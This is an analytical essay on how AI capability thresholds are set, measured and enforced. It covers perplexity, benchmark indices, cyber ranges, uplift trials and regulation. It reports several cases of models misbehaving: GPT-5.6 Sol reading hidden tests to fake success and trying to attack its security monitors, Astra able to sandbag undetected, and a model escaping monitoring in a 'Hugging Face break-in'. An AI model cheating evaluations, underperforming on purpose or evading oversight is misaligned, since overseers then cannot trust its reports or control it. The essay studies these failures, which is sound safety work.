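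We also can't predict from a perplexity score which ability will come next. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which levels, and Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted them. The levels in OpenAI's table come from looking back at a few models from one company. Perplexity appears to track how much general ability later training can draw on, so a sharp fall is a good reason to look for new dangers, but a stable score is weak evidence that there are none.

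### Responses from researchers and Anthropic

Some researchers who study AI risk welcomed the essay. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped other companies would publish their scores. thezvi reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for disclosing more than Anthropic had. No other developer had agreed to the proposal when The Vanguard USA covered it.

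Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set out a different trigger on 30 November, a few hours before Altman and Brockman published their statement, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines principles for American legislation on frontier AI. He thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely.

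Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. Under his proposal, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei suggests no values for them. thezvi likewise complains that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Amodei has not specified a scale for his thresholds, and OpenAI has not set a limit on the scale it proposed.

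Amodei proposes another trigger to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The developer could still use the model for safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on models that perform better than any before them, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

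"Much more capable" also needs a scale. GPT-5.2 would obviously count as an advance on GPT-4 if judged by the tasks it could complete, but it would hardly count as one if judged by perplexity, and then no waiting period would apply. If a law left the measure open, each developer would have a reason to choose the one that made its new model look least impressive.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar instead called for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one. His phrase is circular in the same way as "powerful enough to cause catastrophe".

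Others would limit how fast companies can develop AI, whatever their models can do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work, sort it into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the share spent on each. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute at a company that isn't slowing down and 20% at one that is. They concede that a basic version of the system would be too easy to cheat, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Limiting research compute would slow the discovery of better training methods, which a limit on finished models would not, but it would not show whether an existing model is dangerous.

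### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A scale built from task scores avoids some of perplexity's problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Its statistical method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best explain all the scores together. In simplified form:

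expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

The steepness *s* sets how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with ability. The following example uses invented values, with a steepness of 0.1 for both benchmarks:

| Model's ability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 140 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 165 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 73% | 18% |
| 160 | 88% | 38% |
| 170 | 95% | 62% |

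A rise in the index from 160 to 170 corresponds to a gain of only 7 points on the easier benchmark but 24 on the harder one. If some models have taken both tests, the method can put an old model that took only the easier test on the same scale as a new one that took only the harder test. The index can keep rising after models score nearly full marks on the old benchmarks, as long as testers keep adding harder ones.

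The index covers gains from reasoning, since testers score the finished model. Outsiders can also test any model they can use. But the scores are available only after the developer has trained the model. The same is true of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. The index averages over the skills that people have written benchmarks for, so it could miss a rare but dangerous skill. New benchmarks can change the estimates for old models, so a rule that used the index would have to specify which edition it meant.

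### Choosing a scale for each decision

Since the scales become available at different times, a rule can use them for different decisions. It might require a developer to notify the regulator before any training run above 10^25 FLOP. If the model's log-perplexity then fell 0.03 below that of the last model the regulator had reviewed, the developer would have to stop and look for new dangers. A large rise on a benchmark index would trigger another review before employees could use the finished model. These figures are illustrative, and a regulator would have to test them against past models.

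Letting any one of the scales trigger a review makes cheating harder, because a developer would have to manipulate its results on all of them. It also produces more false alarms, so the review should take little time and money compared with halting development.

| Scale | What it tracks | When people can read it | How a developer could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | The amount of arithmetic used to train a model | Before training, as an estimate | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers; leave some runs out of the count; rely on more reasoning at run time |
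| Perplexity | How well a model predicts a chosen text | Throughout pretraining | Spread out the model's probabilities; choose a text it predicts badly; make the gains after pretraining |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average performance on many benchmarks | After training, once testers have run the benchmarks | Hold back the strongest version; train the model to do badly on known tests |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities research | How much effort a company puts into stronger models | Continuously, from the company's logs | Label capabilities research as safety work or customer service; hide some chips |

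## Testing whether a model is over the line

A change on a general scale can tell a developer to stop and look for new dangers. Someone then has to determine whether the model has the ability that a threshold describes, which takes five steps:

1. Choose tasks that stand for the threshold.
2. Bring out the best the model can do on them.
3. Fix the pass mark before seeing the results.
4. Allow for error in the measurements.
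5. Decide who signs.

Two careful teams can make different choices at any of these steps and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

### Tasks that stand for the threshold

Testers can't let a model attack real hospitals and banks, so they build substitutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a small target to retrieve a hidden item, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

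The range is easier than many real networks. It has no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the attack starts with access to the network already gained. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity requires "hardened" targets, so even succeeding in ten out of ten attempts on this range would not show that a model had reached that tier.

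A failure can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial control systems.

A model may also have seen the answers. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included the solutions, a problem called contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The test itself can also leak answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires a biology test in which models had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some model versions worked out that only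 one would, because a setting on the test computer had a name containing "single_true".

### Bringing out the best the model can do

A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. OpenAI therefore describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra might do.

Time is the easiest of these to vary. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for a separate set of shorter tasks. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under that cap, and without it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI chose the cap to compare models over several years, which is sensible, but using it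 in a determination would be a mistake because an attacker can buy more tokens.

Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A determination based on the earlier version would have been out of date, even though the model's name had not changed.

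Refusals make a model look weaker in another way. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines a question gets no marks for knowing the answer. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. Its four tests for the High tier in biology and chemistry show how much difference this makes for Astra:

| Test | Pass mark | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
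| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four tests on the ordinary scores and three on the adjusted ones. The test it passes only after adjustment has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly, and it declined or only partly answered another 16 that the adjustment counts as correct. It would have reached the pass mark if it knew ten of those 16 answers. OpenAI treats Astra as High in this area as a precaution. The adjustment probably overstates what Astra knows, and a cleaner method is to test a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for the Critical tier in biology, where Astra fell short on all four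 current tests.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could strategically underperform without being caught in adversarial tests, where testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This makes a low score from a model of this class less reassuring, though it doesn't suggest that Astra held back in its ordinary tests.

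### Fixing the pass mark first

People who choose a pass mark after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the verdict they want. OpenAI based three of the four marks in the table on roughly the scores of the top fifth of human experts, and the fourth on the experts' most common answers. It set the marks for three newer tests of the Critical tier using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls all of these marks "indicative" and concedes that the newer ones were difficult to set.

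The scoring rules also need to be set in advance, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, it found ways to see the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR expresses its 50% time horizon in the hours a person would need for the task. METR (2026) calculated Sol's horizon in three ways, and the table compares the results with an invented threshold of one 40-hour working week.

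| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Over 40 hours? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure | Yes |

All three rows cover the same model and the same answers. Under the usual scoring rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, Sol can handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

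How testers should score cheating depends on the harm the threshold covers. A model that fakes the result of an experiment has not done the research, so a threshold for automated AI research should count cheating as failure. But if the threshold concerns hacking, breaking into the test environment may be evidence of that skill, so testers should record it separately instead of giving it a zero. Excluding attempts that involve cheating is not neutral, because doing so left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it had most to learn from.

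METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgments on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That was a reasonable use of the evidence, but a rule based only on the time horizon would not have produced a usable answer.

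### What ten runs can establish

Even with good tasks and clear scoring, a short series of runs gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that the model fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A tester who sees no successes in ten runs can therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

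| Successes | True success rates that fit the result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 in 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 in 299 | Up to 1% |
| 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 in 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 in 100 | 21% to 40% |

(The first two rows use a one-sided 95% limit, and the others a two-sided 95% interval.)

The early version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs of The Last Ones, so its true success rate might be anywhere from one in fifteen to nearly two in three. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, but if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. These runs alone would make the improvement no more than a plausible guess. AISI has further evidence that the newer version is stronger, since it also completed Cooling Tower.

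How much this uncertainty matters depends on the threshold. If the model must succeed at least half the time, 3 successes in 10 is inconclusive, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would score 3 or lower in 17% of such tests. The result is much clearer if the threshold concerns an attacker who can try 50 times, since even a true rate of 7% would give a 97% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

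Extra runs reduce only the error from chance. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would measure precisely how well a model attacks one undefended network. Testers would learn more about real networks by building ten different test networks.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of what a model tends to do. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. If there were 50 independent tests, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. OpenAI later added a note to its system card that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

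### A trial with 153 novices

Some thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, so testing for them requires human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

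The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

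They also lowered one success criterion to a fifth of its original level after the trial had ended, but before they knew who was in which group. The change would be alarming if they had known. A rule on pass marks could allow such corrections, as long as the person making them can't tell which verdict the change would make more likely.

Such a trial would need far more people to detect an uplift of 1.1 times, the limit in the earlier example of 20 attempted attacks. That uplift would raise completion from 6.6% to about 7.3%. Detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 23,000 people in each group, 300 times as many as took part. Testers would need fewer people with an easier task. In the trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and from that starting point about 1,250 people per group would be enough, although an uplift in growing cells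 is not the same as an uplift in making a weapon.

The trial was also unlikely to detect much larger effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. So the main result doesn't show that AI was useless to novices.

The estimate is still useful if the threshold is high enough. A threefold uplift on a typical task lies outside the interval, so a regulator with that threshold could conclude that these models, with these users, were probably below it. Better models or more skilled users might reach it. Two in five of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

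### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI took less than a month to decide how to classify Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical tier. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

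OpenAI acted on the suspicion without waiting for proof. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work for risky actions. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It gave three main pieces of evidence:

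- Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench.
- It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer set of 20 flaws, using far fewer tokens, and found two unknown flaws along the way.
- In assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

The third item is the most relevant, because it concerns real, hardened software and flaws that nobody could have put in the training data. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two, though they may count as many because each runs on an enormous number of machines. The threshold also rules out human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how much the experts guided the model. A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out a whole attack from a general goal,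 but OpenAI gives no separate result for that. The evidence makes the designation credible, though an outsider could not reproduce the results.

OpenAI said the designation means that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". Because of that condition, OpenAI could release the model two days later without changing the designation. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added filters and monitors, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The published test results come from a setup with special access that ordinary users do not get.

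Astra therefore stayed at the Critical tier, and OpenAI repeated the designation on the day of release. OpenAI had reduced the model's affordances and its propensity to help attackers, and therefore its likely influence, but its capability was unchanged. A criterion based on influence might have placed the restricted version below the line.

Testers also need to measure separately how much the restrictions reduce Astra's influence. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once. The filters, monitoring and account checks have to stop most of the attempts that get past those refusals, so testers should measure the whole system as well as the model.

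### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

OpenAI's words on 7 August describe one of two policies for handling uncertainty. A developer can treat a threshold as crossed until the tests rule it out, or as not crossed until they prove it. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate on some attack, and testers want 95% confidence either way:

| Runs | Successes that rule the ability out | Successes that prove it | Undecided |
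| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | None possible | 4 or more | 0 to 3 |
| 30 | 0 | 7 or more | 1 to 6 |
| 100 | 0 to 4 | 16 or more | 5 to 15 |

The two policies give opposite answers for every result in the last column. With ten runs, "cannot rule out" would put even a completely incapable model over the line, while requiring positive proof would clear a model that succeeded three times. The novice trial has the same problem with an uplift threshold of 1.1 times, because its interval includes both no uplift and a doubling.

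The policies also give developers different incentives for testing. If a model is over the line only when tests prove it has a dangerous ability, a developer benefits from small, weak tests, because an inconclusive result lets it go ahead. Under a "cannot rule out" policy, the developer needs better tests to clear its model. This is a strong argument for the stricter policy, provided that someone specifies how much confidence is needed to rule out an ability. Otherwise, a developer can still decide that any result is enough.

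The stricter policy increases computing costs and slows research. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered, and that a significant number of research tasks were still on hold. It had also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run. Some of this was due to the Hugging Face incident rather than the Astra decision. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The safeguards may slow defenders looking for flaws in their own software without slowing attackers who use other tools.

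False alarms can also damage a developer's credibility. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is a fair reason to question alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about capability, because a quiet period can have causes other than a lack of capability.

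A simple calculation can help a developer choose between the policies. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the line, *D* the cost of restricting a model that is not, and *H* the expected harm from failing to restrict one that is. Restricting the model is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*). If a needless delay costs $1 billion and a missed danger costs $50 billion, the developer should restrict the model once *p* passes about 2%. If the missed danger costs only $2 billion, the threshold rises to about 33%. These figures are invented, and real estimates would be rough, but the comparison shows why "cannot rule out" suits severe and irreversible harms better than mild ones.

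Waiting for proof is also slow when the threshold is a rate of progress. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Suppose an index of capabilities normally rises one point a month, and each measurement is typically off by two points. After three months at double speed, the index would be three points higher than expected, which is about the typical error in comparing two measurements. The gap would take about six months to become clear by the usual statistical standard, and by then the developer would have made a year's worth of normal progress. To act earlier, the developer would have to rely on suspicion, perhaps based on signs such as how much research its models complete without help.

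The two policies can also be used in sequence, as they were with Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused some work on suspicion alone, since both steps were easy to undo, and collected stronger evidence before making the formal designation. It does the same on a smaller scale in its monitoring. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

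### Who signs

The incentives of whoever decides that the evidence is good enough matter most when the result is inconclusive. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The leaders who make the decision therefore also bear the commercial cost of a delay. They accepted that cost with Astra, but a criterion should not depend on them always doing so.

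Outside testers provide a limited check. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. To give an independent verdict, a tester needs the right to publish it and enough access to the model to know when a low score results from a poor test.

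## Wording, enforcing and revising the threshold

A tester's right to publish is of little use if the threshold is worded so loosely that a developer can accept every finding and still deny that its model has crossed it. Once a verdict can stop a release or bring a fine, the people affected will interpret the wording to suit themselves.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests that thresholds should include specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for agreement among evaluators with the same resources, which is harder to achieve. If observers disagree about the same set of results, the wording of the threshold is probably at fault. Evaluators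 run their own tests, so they may also disagree because one team chose easier tasks or drew better performance from the model.

### Running the agreement test on a draft

A drafter can start with the cheaper version, which needs only paper. Five teams from different employers receive the same short case files, and each writes down a verdict and a reason without conferring. Most of the cases should be close to the line. Suppose the draft covers any model "able to carry out a cyberattack on hospitals that kills more than 1,000 people", and the teams return these invented results:

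| What the case file describes | Teams that say "over the line" | Pairs of teams that agree | What divided them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts when testers give it an employee's password | 3 of 5 | 40% | Whether to assume a stolen password |
| It succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts without one | 2 of 5 | 40% | How often "able" means |
| It refuses every request, but a version trained not to refuse succeeds in 9 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 60% | Whether refusals count |
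| It fails all 10 attempts | 0 of 5 | 100% | Nothing |

On average, 60% of the pairs agree, which sounds tolerable. But 9 of the 20 verdicts were "over the line", and teams voting at random in that proportion would agree 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

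Corrected for chance, agreement here is (0.60 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.19, so the draft does little better than chance. The correction matters even more when most cases are easy. If teams voted at random but said "not over" 90% of the time, 82% of pairs would agree.

The drafter can use the reasons in the last column to decide which words to add. The next round needs new case files, because the teams will remember how they settled the old ones. After that, the drafter can give at least two teams the model itself, with equal budgets and tools, and see whether they still reach the same verdict. The drafter should also tell half the teams that an "over the line" verdict would delay their employer's product. If their verdicts are more lenient than the others', the wording leaves too much room for self-interest.

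Evaluators can agree on whether a model meets a criterion even if the criterion is a poor test of danger. In the last row of the table, all five teams cleared the model, although its ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The UK government thought it unlikely that anyone could define a set of observations that would detect every identified risk reliably enough. It suggested that assessors also consider unexpected findings and expert forecasts, which brings back some of the judgement that exact wording removes.

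### An exact rule or a broad standard

A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a safe speed is a standard. A driver can follow the rule by checking the speedometer, but the rule is too lax on ice and too strict on an empty road at noon. The standard adapts to both conditions, but drivers learn what it requires only when a court rules that they drove too fast.

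The best argument for a rule in AI is that the people applying it will be under pressure. A company with billions of dollars at stake can argue for weeks about whether assistance is "meaningful", but a numerical limit leaves it little to negotiate with the official enforcing it. Competitors can also see that the limit applies equally to everyone. Some participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) favoured compute thresholds partly because outsiders can verify them.

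Developers will work right up to a numerical threshold. If the limit is a 20% success rate on some attack, a developer can stop training at 19% and give the model better tools after the test. The UK government recommends lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action before a model reaches the level of real concern. A buffer at 10% would help with accidental overshoot, but a developer could still stop at 9%. The number also goes out of date, as compute thresholds do.

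A standard can cover a danger that nobody foresaw. If there were evidence that a model could shut down the water supply, an official could act on it under a standard but not under a rule about hospital networks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar argument for requiring safety cases, which use structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough. Developers, who know their systems best, can choose the methods that suit each one, so the requirement should remain useful as the technology changes.

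Whoever interprets a standard holds most of the power. When Altman and Brockman called for shared limits in November 2026, they wrote that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". OpenAI also wants the standards to accommodate different technical approaches and promote consistent application. These aims conflict, because the more approaches a standard accepts, the harder it is to tell whether two companies have met the same requirement. Any workable criterion requires some judgment, but that makes it more important who judges, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle what role governments could have.

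Drafters can use a numerical rule to trigger a review and a standard to decide its outcome. A false alarm then leads to a review instead of a cancelled product, so the threshold can be strict and crude.

### The European procedure

EU legislators combined the two in this way. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the classification of a general-purpose model works as follows:

1. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. If the provider knows earlier that the model will meet it, the two weeks run from then.
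2. The provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject arguments that the provider has not substantiated well enough.
3. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
4. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and objective reasons.

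The provider of a model above the compute threshold must show that the model is an exception, whereas the Commission must make the case for designating a model below it. A provider whose model is dangerous but was trained with less compute than the threshold therefore has no duty to notify based on compute alone, and designation depends largely on whether the Commission or the panel finds out about the model.

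A classified model is not banned, but its provider has to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

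The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure that does not need a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. This is much faster than amending the Act. But if training efficiency triples each year, a developer needs about 24% less compute for the same ability after three months and 42% less after six, so a new threshold could be partly out of date by the time it takes effect.

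### State laws that enforce a company's own words

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer, not a government agency, decides whether a particular model has crossed one. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the maximum European fine or the cost of delaying a major model.

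This arrangement makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also rewards vagueness. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that succeeds in 5% or more of test attacks, and another promises not to release a model if it sees "meaningful" risk. If both release models that succeed in 8% of the attacks, the first is in breach, but the second can say that it did not consider the risk meaningful. Unless legislators set a minimum level of precision, the more exact company takes on more legal risk for the same conduct.

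Illinois adds outside auditors starting in 2028. They can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own procedure, but if the threshold is vague, they have little to compare the results with. If the law required companies to run the agreement test on their thresholds, auditors could at least report how often independent teams reached the same verdict.

California requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Only the legislature can make those updates, so revising the law may take a year or more, whereas a developer can revise its own threshold in a month.

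These laws also leave companies with more than one definition to apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A model could therefore exceed the threshold in one document but not the other, so anyone reporting whether a model exceeds the threshold needs to say which document they used.

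### When the company is the judge

Under a purely voluntary policy, the developer writes the threshold, tests the model, judges the result and can change the policy afterwards. Raman and colleagues consider this inadequate because companies and the public differ in how much risk they will accept. They cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risk. There is less support for any particular penalty. Most participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* agreed that companies should disclose a breach publicly, but they disagreed about what else companies should do.

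Two revisions in 2026 show what can happen to a voluntary threshold as models approach it. Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that outsiders could not fully examine the thresholds behind that pledge. Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons and shared its list of specific capabilities only with selected organisations.

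Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Transformer covered the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

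Anthropic's argument is serious, and Altman and Brockman later gave a similar reason for wanting shared standards. But under the new condition, whether a company has to pause depends on its competitors. If two companies have equally dangerous models and both adopt this condition, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, whereas the old pledge would have applied to both. OpenAI had introduced a milder version of this idea in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism.

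After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, InfoCom reports, and described the decision as independent of any safety incident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Companies will evidently slow down without a rule that forces them to, but outsiders have lost a commitment they could hold Anthropic to if it chose not to pause next time.

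OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it announced that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical tier for cybersecurity. It said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect the capabilities and environments of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023 and that OpenAI denied it was simply reacting to the Hugging Face break-in.

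That incident supports the case for a rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that requires strong safeguards only after a model reaches a tier will fail whenever the company misjudges which tier the model has reached.

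The critics mainly worry about whether anyone can hold OpenAI to the result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, had called the framework's standard for safeguards at the High tier "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. Who does the assessing is also in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

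OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". This documentation and the safety reviews OpenAI described in November may well make its models safer, but until it publishes a new framework, its published thresholds remain the ones it says need to change.

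That month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also signed agreements giving four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems.

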